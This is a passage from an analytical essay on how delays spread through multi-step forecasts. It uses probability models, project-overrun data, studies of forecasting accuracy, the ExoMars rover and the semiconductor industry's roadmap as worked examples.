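2ᵀ = 2ˢ + ln 2 ≈ 2ˢ + 0.693.

If the stage starts on time, s is 0 and 2ᵀ is 1.693, so T is 0.76 years, or about 9 months. If it starts a year late, 2ᵀ is 2.693 and T is 1.43 years. The stage then takes about 5 months, so it ends 8 months late instead of 12.

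For a small delay, the fraction of the delay that carries through to the finish is r(s) / r(T), the rate at the start divided by the rate at the finish. A team that starts a day late loses a day's work at the slow starting rate and makes it up at the faster finishing rate. In this example the fraction is 1 / 1.693, or 0.59, so starting a day late delays the finish by about 14 hours.

A longer stage makes up more of a late start. A stage that needs ten units of work instead of one takes almost exactly three years, and starting it a year late delays the end by only two months. But a stage can never make up more time than it would have taken if it had started on time. The one-unit stage would have taken 9 months, so if it starts three years late, it still ends 28 months late.

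If the rate falls, delays grow under the same equation. The table compares a rate that doubles every year, a constant rate, and a rate that halves every year. In each case the rate is one unit a year at time 0 and the stage needs one unit.

| Start late by | End late by, if the rate doubles yearly | End late by, if the rate is constant | End late by, if the rate halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 3 months | 12.7 months |
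| 6 months | 3.8 months | 6 months | 53.5 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 12 months | never ends |

With a halving rate, the total work the team could ever do after time s is 2⁻ˢ / ln 2, or about 1.44 × 2⁻ˢ units. This is less than one unit if the stage starts more than about 6.3 months late, so the stage will never be finished. Nothing visible changes at that point, because the team is still working and a progress report would describe the stage as slow.

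The Rosalind Franklin rover runs on solar power, so it will get less done each day on Mars in the northern autumn and winter, when it can work fewer hours. It also needs to complete its main work before the season of global dust storms, according to ESA's *ExoMars journey* (2025). The mission's planners therefore chose a journey of about two years instead of the usual nine months, so that the rover lands in the northern spring, according to ESA's *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin (RFM)*. Arriving more than a year later gives the rover better light during the 218 Martian days it is designed to work.

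A rising rate of progress shortens a delay only if the rate keeps rising while the project waits. Cheaper equipment, or the growing computing power available to AI companies, may still help a team that starts late. Skill that a team gains by doing the work doesn't grow until the team starts, so starting a year late means finishing a full year late. Many cases fall in between, because the cause of the delay also slows the growth. If the year of delay brings only half the growth that the forecast assumed, the rate at the start is 1.41 units a year instead of 2, and the one-unit stage ends almost 10 months late instead of 8. A recession that delays a project may well have this effect, because it also reduces spending on the tools the project was going to use.

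### Races

A date can also matter because of what somebody else will have done by then. Suppose a forecaster expects process A to finish two years before process B, and the error in each forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one year. If the errors are independent, A's lead over B is also normally distributed, with an average of 2 years and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 years. A lead of zero is 2 / 1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations below the average, so A finishes first with a probability of 92%.

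If A is delayed by 18 months and B is not, A's average lead shrinks to half a year, and the probability that A comes first falls to 64%. If A is delayed by three years, B leads by a year on average, and A's probability falls to 24%. The first month of delay lowers A's probability by a little under one percentage point, but once A and B have the same average arrival date, another month lowers it by more than two.

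This assumes that the cause of A's delay did not also delay B. If a shortage of engineers delays both by three years, A keeps its lead and its 92%. A forecaster who sees A miss a date therefore needs to know what caused the delay and whether the same cause affects B. When rivals buy from the same suppliers and hire from the same pool of workers, their order can be forecast more reliably than their dates.

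Suppose a neighbouring island is racing to build a pier too, and the ferry company will send its only boat to whichever island finishes first. The council expects to finish two years ahead. If it finishes second, every milestone in the scenario still happens. Both islands get a pier, the ferry service starts, and somebody builds a hotel for the passengers. But the boat and the hotel are on the other island, and the council has paid for a pier that only fishermen use.

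The delay changes the chance of a hotel as well as its date. Suppose the council's island has a 90% chance of getting a hotel if its pier is first and a 10% chance if its pier is second. With the original two-year lead, the chance of a hotel is 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 10%, or 84%. An 18-month delay to the pier lowers it to 61%, and a three-year delay lowers it to 29%.

Someone who checked only whether a ferry was running would miss much of this. The ferry needs only one pier, so if the council's pier is three years late, the service starts on average about 22 months later than forecast, and that person would record a moderate shift.

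The limits on how far a delay can spread do not apply to a race, because they assume that each step depends on the same things whatever happens earlier. The winner of a race determines which steps come next and what they depend on. A scenario that contains a race is therefore two scenarios with the same beginning, and the author has usually written out only one.

The Rosalind Franklin rover lost its lead over Perseverance this way. Until May 2016 it was due to launch in 2018, one window ahead of Perseverance. Its first slip moved the launch to July 2020, the same month as Perseverance's, and its second put it behind. Perseverance left on 30 July 2020 and has been working on Mars since February 2021. Because of the launch windows, Rosalind Franklin went from about two years ahead to level and then to two years behind, without the gradual narrowing that the normal distribution implies.

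That reversal has done little harm, because the European rover's main task did not depend on being first. Both rovers look for signs of past life, but Perseverance collects samples from near the surface, while Rosalind Franklin's drill will reach two metres. According to ESA, no mission has looked for organic molecules deeper than about 15 centimetres, a record the Viking landers set in the 1970s.

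The same slips also moved the launch from before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to after it. A launch in 2018 or 2020 would have used the rover's Russian rocket and lander before Europe broke with Russia, but a launch in September 2022 would have needed them six months after the break. ExoMars planners could not have listed the invasion as a competing process in any schedule, and until it began, a two-year slip seemed to mean only added expense and a longer wait.

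## What a missed date is evidence of

When ESA and Roscosmos moved their rover's launch from 2018 to 2020, the dates that depended on it moved too. The delay also gave forecasters reason to reconsider whether the rover would ever fly and how far to trust the remaining estimates. A missed date is evidence about both, and forecasters can often calculate how strong that evidence is.

### Will it happen at all?

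*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) poses a puzzle about a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens four drawers and doesn't find the letter. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk?

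Suppose a letter is equally likely to be in any of ten desk drawers, two of which are locked and stand for "somewhere else". After four unlocked drawers turn out to be empty, four of the six remaining drawers are unlocked, so the chance that the letter is in one of them is 4/6, or 67%.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
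| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Long-term hope (middle column) falls slowly at first and then quickly. Short-term hope (last column) rises because fewer drawers are left.

Waiting for a late step works in the same way. Let p be the chance that the step will ever happen, and let S(t) be the chance that, if it will, it still hasn't happened after time t. There are two ways to be still waiting at time t. Either the step is coming but slow, which has a probability of p·S(t), or it is never coming, which has a probability of 1 − p. The chance that it is still coming is the first as a share of the two together:

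p·S(t) / (p·S(t) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.80 and a step that will eventually happen takes three years on average. Suppose also that its chance of arriving in the next month doesn't depend on how long people have already waited, so the wait is exponential and S(t) = e^(−t/3). After two years without the step, S is 0.51 and the chance that it will ever happen has fallen from 0.80 to 0.67. After six years, S is 0.14 and the chance is 0.35. The first section's formula for a slipped scenario, (E − D) / (1 − D), gives the same answers when E is p and D is the chance of arrival by time t.

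In this example, the chance that the step arrives within the next year also falls, from 23% at the start to 19% after two years of waiting and 10% after six. In the desk search, the chance of finding the item in the next drawer rises because the number of drawers is limited, whereas an exponential wait has no fixed end.

The narrower the forecast's range, the faster a delay should lower the probability that the step will ever happen. Suppose the forecaster expected the step after three years, with a standard deviation of six months. If it hasn't happened after four years, S is 2.3%, and the chance that it ever will is 8%. Few people lose confidence that quickly over a one-year delay, and they are usually right not to, because such a large miss is also evidence that the forecaster's range was too narrow. In that case, the ranges for later steps were probably too narrow as well.

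A delay is evidence about whether a step will succeed only if people spent that time attempting it. The Rosalind Franklin rover has needed a new rocket and a new lander since 2022, so the delay since then is no evidence about whether its drill will work on Mars. When a step is late only because an earlier one was late, its own chance of success does not change.

Falk and colleagues gave the desk puzzle, and a matching one about a late-night bus, to 61 students. Thirty-five saw that long-term hope falls, but only 12 also saw that short-term hope rises, and nobody gave a fully correct set of numbers. Many students kept the long-term figure at 80% as more drawers turned out to be empty. Others kept the short-term figure at 10% and took ten points off the long-term figure for each empty drawer, ending at 10% after seven drawers instead of 33%. A defender who stays just as confident in a late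 forecast makes the first mistake, and a critic who deducts the same amount for each year without the event makes the second. Redrawing the desk with two locked drawers helped 18 of 54 new students find the right answer, but none of them could then solve the bus problem.

A capable team's continued work on a late step is weaker evidence that the step can be done than it looks. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who can invest in many different projects, at most one of which will succeed. It shows that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until a project succeeds, and that there is some chance none ever will. Searching a desk for a letter that may not be there suggests why. If the first drawer was worth opening for a one-in-ten chance of finding the letter, then after four empty drawers the fifth is worth opening for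 a one-in-six chance, even though the letter is now less likely to be in the desk.

### How much longer?

If the step will eventually happen, the expected time left is the area under the curve S beyond the present moment t, divided by S(t). The table applies this to three steps that each take 12 months on average. The first step's duration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 months, the second's is exponential, and the third's has a heavy tail, meaning that very long durations are rare but much more likely than in the other two.

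| Months already taken | Time left, normal | Time left, exponential | Time left, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 2.4 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 18 | 1.1 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 0.7 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The heavy-tailed step takes at least 6 months, and from then on the chance that it takes longer than t months is S(t) = (6/t)². The expected time left is the area under S beyond t, which is 36/t, divided by S(t). This equals t, the time already taken. If the exponent is α instead of 2, the expected time left is t / (α − 1), which is longer for smaller α and infinite when α is 1 or less.

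Being long overdue suggests that a step is close only in the second column, though people often feel that it always does. In the last column, every month of waiting adds a month to the expected remaining wait. But that average depends heavily on a few very long cases, and half of the steps still unfinished after 24 months finish within the next 10.

Heavy tails can arise because nobody knows how hard a step is. Suppose half the steps take 6 months on average and half take 18, with exponential waits, and observers can't tell the two kinds apart. The expected time at the start is 12 months. A step still unfinished after a year is 79% likely to be a slow one, so the expected time left has grown to 15.5 months. After two years it is about 17 months. The hope function is the extreme case where the slow steps never finish.

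Real projects are often late. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* cites a figure from Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 study for the British transport department, has the best schedule data here. It compares the planned and actual time from the decision to build until opening for projects in many countries. Its averages leave out the most extreme 5% at each end.

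| | Projects | Median overrun | Average overrun | One in five overran by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 28% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 20% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 17% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 32% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 28% | 58% |

A railway that planners expect to build in five years starts with a one-in-five chance of taking more than eight. Half of such railways are open after six years, so one that is still not open by then has a two-in-five chance of taking more than eight. An IT project's chance of overrunning by more than 58% also doubles, from 20% to about 40%, once it misses its deadline.

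Overrun estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. The typical IT project in the table finished on time, but the median overrun among the 36 British ones with schedule data was 51%. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend? Late? Failure?*, found that the typical project in a sample of 1,355 public-sector IT projects took 24% longer than expected. The transport study's overruns cover only finished projects, because an abandoned project has no opening date. They help estimate how much longer a late project will take, but they are little help in predicting whether it will be completed.

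The transport study also compared forecasts made at different stages, from the first outline to the final business case, for 2,522 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. As projects advanced, the risk of an extreme overrun fell much more than the risk of an ordinary one.

The most extreme overruns are in cost. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types, with average cost overruns ranging from 1% for solar farms to 233% for nuclear waste stores. It also estimates the exponent α of the tail for the projects that went over budget. The exponent is 2.63 for solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines, which builders assemble from many copies of the same parts, and 0.97 for everything else. An α below 1 implies an infinite average overrun. Budgets are finite, so that can't be literally true, and 0.97 is very close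 to the threshold. In practice, a few disasters determine the average, which tends to rise as the sample grows and includes larger disasters. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) had already found the same kind of tail, a power law, in the costs of IT projects.

Schedule overruns seem to be less extreme than cost overruns. In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), one nuclear project in five took more than twice as long as planned, but schedule overruns had a thinner tail than cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, classify one in six of 1,471 IT projects as extreme cases, with cost overruns averaging 200% and schedule overruns of almost 70%. They selected those cases by cost, though, so the schedule overruns would look milder even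 if schedules were just as prone to extremes.

One reason for the difference may be that managers can spend money to protect a date. Budzier's slides, *Challenges, Causes, and Cures of Major Projects*, give the Olympic Games an average cost overrun of 157% and a schedule overrun of zero. The date of the opening ceremony is fixed, so the organisers pay whatever it takes to meet it. When a scenario meets a fixed date, a forecaster should check how much was spent before concluding that the work went to plan.

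### One cause or general slowness

A step forecast to take 12 months took 18, and two more steps, also forecast at 12 months each, follow it. If the cause was a one-off, such as a flood at the test site, the later steps should still take 12 months each. If everything is going at two thirds of the forecast speed, they will take 18 months each. This ratio of actual speed to forecast speed is the pace multiplier.

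| | Forecast | One-off cause | Pace of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step ends | month 12 | month 18 | month 18 |
| Second step ends | month 24 | month 30 | month 36 |
| Third step ends | month 36 | month 42 | month 54 |
| Delay at the end | none | 6 months | 18 months |

The evidence so far fits both explanations equally well, but they predict different durations for the second step: 18 months if the slowness is general and 12 if it isn't. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and each prediction has a standard deviation of 3 months. If the second step takes 15 months, the odds stay even. Each month beyond 15 roughly doubles the odds of general slowness, and each month less roughly halves them. At 13 months general slowness is 21% likely, and at 18 months it is 88% likely. The second step can therefore help the forecaster choose between a 6-month delay and an 18-month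 one before the scenario ends.

Most delays are a mixture. Suppose that a shared influence and each step's own luck both multiply its duration, and that the logarithms of these multipliers are normally distributed with variances a and b. After n steps, the fraction of the average overrun (on the logarithmic scale) to expect in the remaining steps is

n·a / (n·a + b).

If a and b are equal, this fraction is 1/2 after one step. If that step took 1.5 times as long as forecast, later steps should take 1.5^(1/2), or 1.22, times as long as forecast, and the expected delay at the end is about 11 months. If the second step also takes 1.5 times as long, the fraction rises to 2/3 and the multiplier to 1.31.

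If steps vary as much as those in Trietsch and Baker's records, and the shared influence is uncertain by 30%, one step's overrun should hardly change the forecast for the others. Only about 1/9 of the overrun carries over, so if the first step takes 50% too long, forecasters should expect each remaining step to take about 5% longer than forecast. It takes about eight steps before half of their average overrun carries over. A scenario with five or six large milestones may therefore end before the milestones alone can establish its pace. Forecasters who want an earlier answer need a measure they can check more often, such as the number of tests passed each month.

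The pattern of past delays is also evidence about whether the remaining steps will be late. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) analyses schedules in which individual delays have such heavy tails that the sum of several is usually about as large as the largest one. It estimates how late a step will be by tracing each original delay through the network separately, subtracting the slack along the way, and taking the largest result. If delays in a field are like this, one event usually causes most of the delay in a programme that is years late. If a programme is equally late because of small overruns at every step, the overruns are more likely to have a shared cause, and the remaining steps will probably overrun as well.

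Knowing the cause of a delay can show, without any statistics, whether it is a one-off or a sign of general slowness. InSight's vacuum leak was in a single instrument, and repairing it removed the reason for the delay. A shortage of builders on the island would have slowed the ferry terminal and the hotel whether or not the pier had opened late. But people have an interest in calling their own delays one-offs, so a series of different one-off explanations is some evidence of general slowness.

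### Late or wrong?

In 1998 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of experts on world politics who had made five-year forecasts for places such as the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. The experts had given probabilities for several possible outcomes. After the forecasts came due, Tetlock compared experts whose most likely outcome had happened with those whose hadn't, asking how far they agreed with various defences of a forecast. One defence was that the forecast was wrong only about timing and the outcome might still happen.

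The inaccurate forecasters agreed with that defence more than the accurate ones did. Anyone who had forecast that Canada would break up, for example, could easily believe that only the date was wrong, because Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995. Thirty years after that vote, Quebec was still part of Canada.

Tetlock cautioned that the defence may be sound rather than an excuse, and the hope function shows why the difference between the two groups proves little by itself. The inaccurate forecasters are by definition people who thought the outcome likely. Someone who gave it 80% should, after five years without it happening, be less confident than before but still think it more likely than someone who gave it 10%. The experts' agreement with the defence doesn't show whether their confidence fell.

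Checking old forecasts long after their dates can show how often a missed development was only late. Since 1971 the Japanese government has asked thousands of experts, about every five years, when hundreds of possible developments in science and technology would arrive. In these Delphi surveys, experts can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports on panels that reviewed the first five surveys. About 70% of the developments had happened at least in part. The share that had fully happened was larger for older surveys, but the share that had not happened at all, about 30%, was no smaller.

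That is roughly what the hope function predicts for a mixture of slow developments and impossible or unwanted ones. With enough time the slow ones arrive, and nearly everything still outstanding belongs to the other group. The evidence has two weaknesses. First, much of the realization rate comes from topics that only "partly" happened, which is a generous category. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares each survey's topics about twenty years on. In the first survey, 28% had fully happened and 36% partly, but in the fifth the figures were 10% and 58%. Second, the panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because it is often hard to say exactly when a development arrived, so the surveys show that many forecasts came true but not how late.

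The Institute for Future Engineering's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, and again about 70% had happened at least in part. The fifth survey contributed only 147 topics, all of which earlier assessors had marked as unrealised, so topics in this sample were slightly less likely to have happened than those in an unfiltered one.

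The reasons for failure matter as much as the totals. Yokoo found that technical difficulty was the most common reason, but about 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys happened because an alternative technology appeared. Experts in the fifth survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital upgrade of the telephone system, to cover almost every country by 2004. It did not, but people got worldwide digital connections through the internet. A scorer who asks only whether the forecast came true would record a failure, but it would be a reroute in a scenario whose next stage needed only worldwide digital connections.

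In one survey after another, experts moved the expected date for drugs to stop cancer from spreading later. In the ninth survey, in 2009, they expected the technique to be developed in 2023 and in general use in 2032. An exponentially distributed wait produces this pattern, because the expected time left hardly shrinks as the years pass. Experts can also predict dates that are far too late. In the sixth survey they expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015, but Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, just after they had answered.

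The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on many predictions in a book published in 1999, which makes them a useful test. Volunteers scored his predictions for 2009 as about evenly right and wrong, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*. Armstrong then divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, which did considerably worse. Under the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 would count as false or weakly false, and one of a pandemic "around 2018" as true or weakly true. Writing "around" therefore earns a better score for the same events, but it makes it harder to show later that the forecast was wrong.

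A second scoring, years after the first, would remove some of that ambiguity. Suppose most of Kurzweil's 2009 predictions had come true by 2019. He might have been a fixed decade too early, or he might have expected progress at twice its real speed, since ten years of forecast progress took twenty. His 2019 predictions should mostly be true by 2029 in the first case and by 2039 in the second. This is the same test as the second 12-month step, with a batch of predictions in place of each step.

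### What to commit to in advance

"Only the timing was off" is a claim about the future, and others can test it if the forecaster makes certain commitments before the outcome is known.

First, the milestone needs a definition clear enough that no one can dispute whether it happened. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses a "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. In 1988 and 1997, experts and generalists judged which countries would become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, where becoming one required an official declaration backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. A scenario's author should also say beforehand which substitutes count, so that no one has to decide afterwards whether the internet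 fulfils a forecast of an ISDN network.

Near misses need the same treatment. When Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts in 2022, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear proliferation, but not on changes to national borders. They then rescored the forecasts as if some near misses had happened. Counting an Iranian bomb before 2022 increased the specialists' advantage, while counting a nuclear war eliminated it. Anyone who decides after the event which near misses count can therefore change which group appears more accurate.

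The forecaster also needs to commit to a new date or, better, a yearly chance. If the yearly chance is a constant f, the chance that the event happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. For example, a 20% yearly chance gives an overdue event a 67% chance of happening within five years and 89% within ten. "It will come eventually" implies no probability for any period, so no amount of waiting can count against it.

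Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets, agreeing in advance how far each will change its mind under each outcome. Suppose one forecaster thinks a missed milestone is merely late and gives it a 20% chance each year, while another thinks the idea is wrong and gives it 2%. An onlooker who finds them equally credible starts with a 50% chance that the first is right. If the event happens within a year, that chance rises to 91%, because the first forecaster thought the event ten times as likely as the second did. If five more years pass without it, the chance falls to 27%, because five years without the event had a probability of 33% under the first forecast and 90% under the second.

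Tetlock and colleagues propose "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage people to honour such bets. The scorecards are named after the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that defenders of a theory may adjust it after a failure as long as the adjusted theory correctly predicts something new. By that standard, someone defending a late scenario should name and date a later milestone that the scenario would reach if it were slow but not if it were mistaken. A defender who blames a one-off cause has to predict that the next step will take as long as originally forecast. One who blames a slow pace has to predict that the next step will overrun by the same proportion as the last, and cannot switch to the one-off explanation if it doesn't.

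## Semiconductors: a roadmap that went round its late steps

For more than twenty years the chip industry published a forecast that met most of these conditions. It set measurable targets, defined what counted as reaching them, and was reissued with revised dates about every two years. Anyone can therefore compare what engineers planned in 2001 with what chip makers later built.

### How the roadmap worked

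Chip makers build circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the wafer. This printing process is called lithography. The finer the printing, the more transistors (the switches that do a chip's work) fit on a chip. The usual measure of fineness is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines.

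The US Semiconductor Industry Association coordinated the first roadmap in 1992. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998 to create the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts volunteered for that edition. They asked what the industry would need to be able to do by each date up to 2016 to keep chips improving at the historical rate.

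Each generation, or node, took its name from the half-pitch of memory chips, so the "22 nm node" due in 2016 meant a half-pitch of 22 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The roadmap defined the start of production as the point when two companies reached 10,000 parts a month, so suppliers could work backwards from that date. The roadmap's chapter on printing, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001), set the deadline for machines, coatings and masks a year before production.

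The tables also used colour to show whether manufacturers could meet each target. A white cell meant that they had a solution and were refining it, a yellow cell that they knew of one, and a red cell that nobody did. Engineers called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". Kahng (2002), who worked on the roadmap, also defined a red brick as something that needs billions of dollars of research. The ITRS noted that red covered both targets that would probably be met, perhaps late, and targets that never would be, because progress would stop or a work-around would make them irrelevant. A reader therefore could not tell from the colour whether a step was late or mistaken.

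When a target moved, the editors by default shifted the targets linked to it. Most rows in the detailed tables depended on a headline row such as the half-pitch, and if that row moved by a year, they did too. Targets could also move earlier. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 2001 edition moved the 100 nm node to 2003, from 2005 in the 1999 edition. The Red Brick Wall also moved from 2005 to 2003, because the missing solutions were tied to particular sizes, not years.

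The table shows five of the 2001 edition's targets and what became of them.

| | Planned in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | a candidate from 2007 | volume production in 2019 |
| Half-pitch | 22 nm in 2016 | 18 nm in 2018 |
| Transistor gate length | 9 nm in 2016 | 20 nm in 2018 |
| Processor clock frequency | 28.8 GHz in 2016 | about 6 GHz in 2023 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2013 | never |

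### A light source twelve years late

A simple formula gives the finest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. For 193 nm light and a very good lens in air (aperture about 0.93), the limit is 52 nm. The ITRS judged the 45 nm node, due in 2010, to be beyond optical methods and listed several replacements, including electron beams and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

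EUV is difficult to use because air and glass absorb it, so the machines need a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. The 2001 chart lists it as a candidate from the 65 nm node in 2007. Volume production began in 2019, according to SPIE's *For EUV, high-NA hopefully arrives on time*, almost a decade after the first machine of that generation appeared.

Levinson (2002), in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, had allowed that optical printing might continue only if an invention significantly changed how engineers did it. Two such changes arrived. The first was immersion, in which water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer, raising the aperture to about 1.35 and lowering the limit to 36 nm. The 2001 list of options for 45 nm did not include immersion, but ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (2003) lists it alongside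 EUV and electron beams. Such options were added mainly to keep the sizes on schedule, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Will new technical solutions help lithographers in the future?* (2004).

The second change was multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures. If the odd lines are on one mask and the even lines on another, each mask's lines are twice as far apart as the finished ones, so two exposures halve the half-pitch. Holes, which connect one layer to the next, are harder because they are spread in two directions. Two masks double the number of holes in an area, but this reduces the distance between them by only about 30% (1/√2 ≈ 0.7), and halving it takes four masks.

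Each extra exposure needs another mask, pass through the machine and round of etching. By 2018, each pattern also had to line up with the one below to within 3.6 nm. If printing cost is proportional to the number of exposures, a layer that needs four exposures costs four times as much to print as a layer that needs one. Losses also compound. If each extra pass spoiled 1% of the remaining good chips (an invented figure), thirty extra passes would spoil 26% of all the chips.

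Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so Chinese chip makers still make advanced chips by exposing layers repeatedly on older machines. *China Is Blocked Even From EUV* (Park and Hwang, 2026) reports that as the process grows more complex, this method takes longer, costs more and makes it harder to raise the share of chips that work.

For the rest of the industry, working around the late light source kept feature sizes almost on schedule. Extending the 2001 edition's trend two years beyond its last column gives a half-pitch of about 17 nm in 2018. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020) gives the actual figure as 18 nm. That roadmap succeeded the ITRS, whose last edition came out in 2016. A twelve-year delay in the light source therefore set back the milestone it was meant to serve by only a few months. Some makers produced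 that year's generation in two versions, one with EUV and one with immersion.

### Intel's 10 nm process

Multiple patterning contributed to the industry's best-known delay. Intel, then the leading maker of processors, had been introducing new processes at intervals of slightly more than two years. Its first 45 nm processors went on sale in November 2007, its first 32 nm ones in January 2010, 22 nm in April 2012 and 14 nm in the autumn of 2014. At that pace, 10 nm processors would have followed in late 2016 or early 2017.

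In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced that the first 10 nm product would come in the second half of 2017. In April 2018 he moved volume production to 2019 and blamed the large number of exposures some features needed. Intel shipped one 10 nm laptop chip in small numbers in 2018, but other 10 nm processors didn't reach customers until the autumn of 2019, five years after the first 14 nm processors.

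If the cause had been a one-off, the next process, 7 nm, should have followed about two years later, in 2021, as Intel planned. It arrived in December 2023, more than four years after 10 nm. Two intervals of twice the usual length look much more like a stretch than a shift, although 7 nm used EUV and so had new problems of its own.

Intel's delay did not hold up the industry's milestones. The roadmap dated a node by when the first two companies reached production, so one company could fall years behind without moving the date, provided two others kept advancing. Intel lost its lead, and the Taiwanese company TSMC began volume production of a comparable process in 2018.

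The industry as a whole has slowed by much less. The 2001 contributors noted that new nodes had been arriving about every two years and expected the interval to go back to three. IEEE lists new processor generations in 2018, 2020 and 2022, then in 2025, 2028, 2031 and 2034. If the dates hold, the three-year interval has arrived about two decades later than expected in 2001.

### The end of faster clocks

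A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it takes each second. In the roadmap's model up to 2000, frequency doubled with every generation. A factor of 1.4 came from faster transistors and another 1.4 from dividing the work into shorter steps. The more cautious 2001 edition still projected a rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

The plan depended on voltage. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

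C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V the voltage and f the frequency. Suppose that engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of what it was and lower the voltage to match. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while f can rise to 1/0.7, or 1.43. Each transistor then uses 0.49 times as much power and takes up 0.49 times as much area, so the chip runs faster without getting any hotter.

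If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as one from the previous generation but takes up half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles. Voltage stopped falling because a transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to switch on, and lowering that threshold by about a tenth of a volt makes the transistor leak roughly ten times as much current when it is off.

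The 2001 edition's target for 2004 was 4.0 GHz. Intel planned a 4 GHz Pentium 4 for that year but cancelled it in October and stopped at 3.8 GHz. Later editions kept lowering the forecast, and the 2013 edition projected growth of 4% a year, which would double frequency in about 18 years. The revisions lagged behind the engineering. Editors had listed reasons for slower growth since 2001 but did not add the limit on heat until 2007. The 2001 edition had forecast 5.6 GHz for 2006, but Intel did not sell a desktop processor capable of 6 GHz until 2023, and then only in short bursts.

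The frequency targets broke down because they needed voltage to keep falling, and it had stopped. Transistors kept shrinking, since that did not depend on frequency, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Total speed kept rising for work that can be divided between processors, so for anyone whose goal was more computing per chip, the same event was a reroute. Programs that have to run one step after another gained far less.

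### The wafer nobody needed

Larger wafers make chips cheaper because many steps treat a whole wafer at once. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of the standard 300 mm one. The 2001 edition scheduled the move to 450 mm for 2013. By March 2010, the plan was for pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016, according to Allan (2010). The delay then looked like an ordinary slip of one to three years.

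ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, paused its work on machines for 450 mm wafers in late 2013. Intel, TSMC, Samsung and two other companies had been developing the technology together in New York State, and their consortium wound down at the end of 2016. The industry has had no date for adopting 450 mm wafers since.

One reason is the cost of printing. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one small field at a time, so a larger wafer needs proportionately more exposures. ITRS contributors had warned in 2001 that printing might take a growing share of the cost. If a larger wafer multiplies printing costs by 2.25 and all other costs by 1.5, the cost per square millimetre falls by 25% when printing is a quarter of the original total, but by only 17% when it is half. Multiple patterning, the substitute for EUV, raised printing's share and so probably weakened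 the case for larger wafers.

Nothing later in the roadmap needed 450 mm wafers. They would have lowered costs, but every later node went ahead on 300 mm wafers. Dropping a milestone that nothing depends on doesn't harm the rest of a scenario, but a count of missed dates would give it the same weight as the end of frequency growth.

### High-NA machines in 2026

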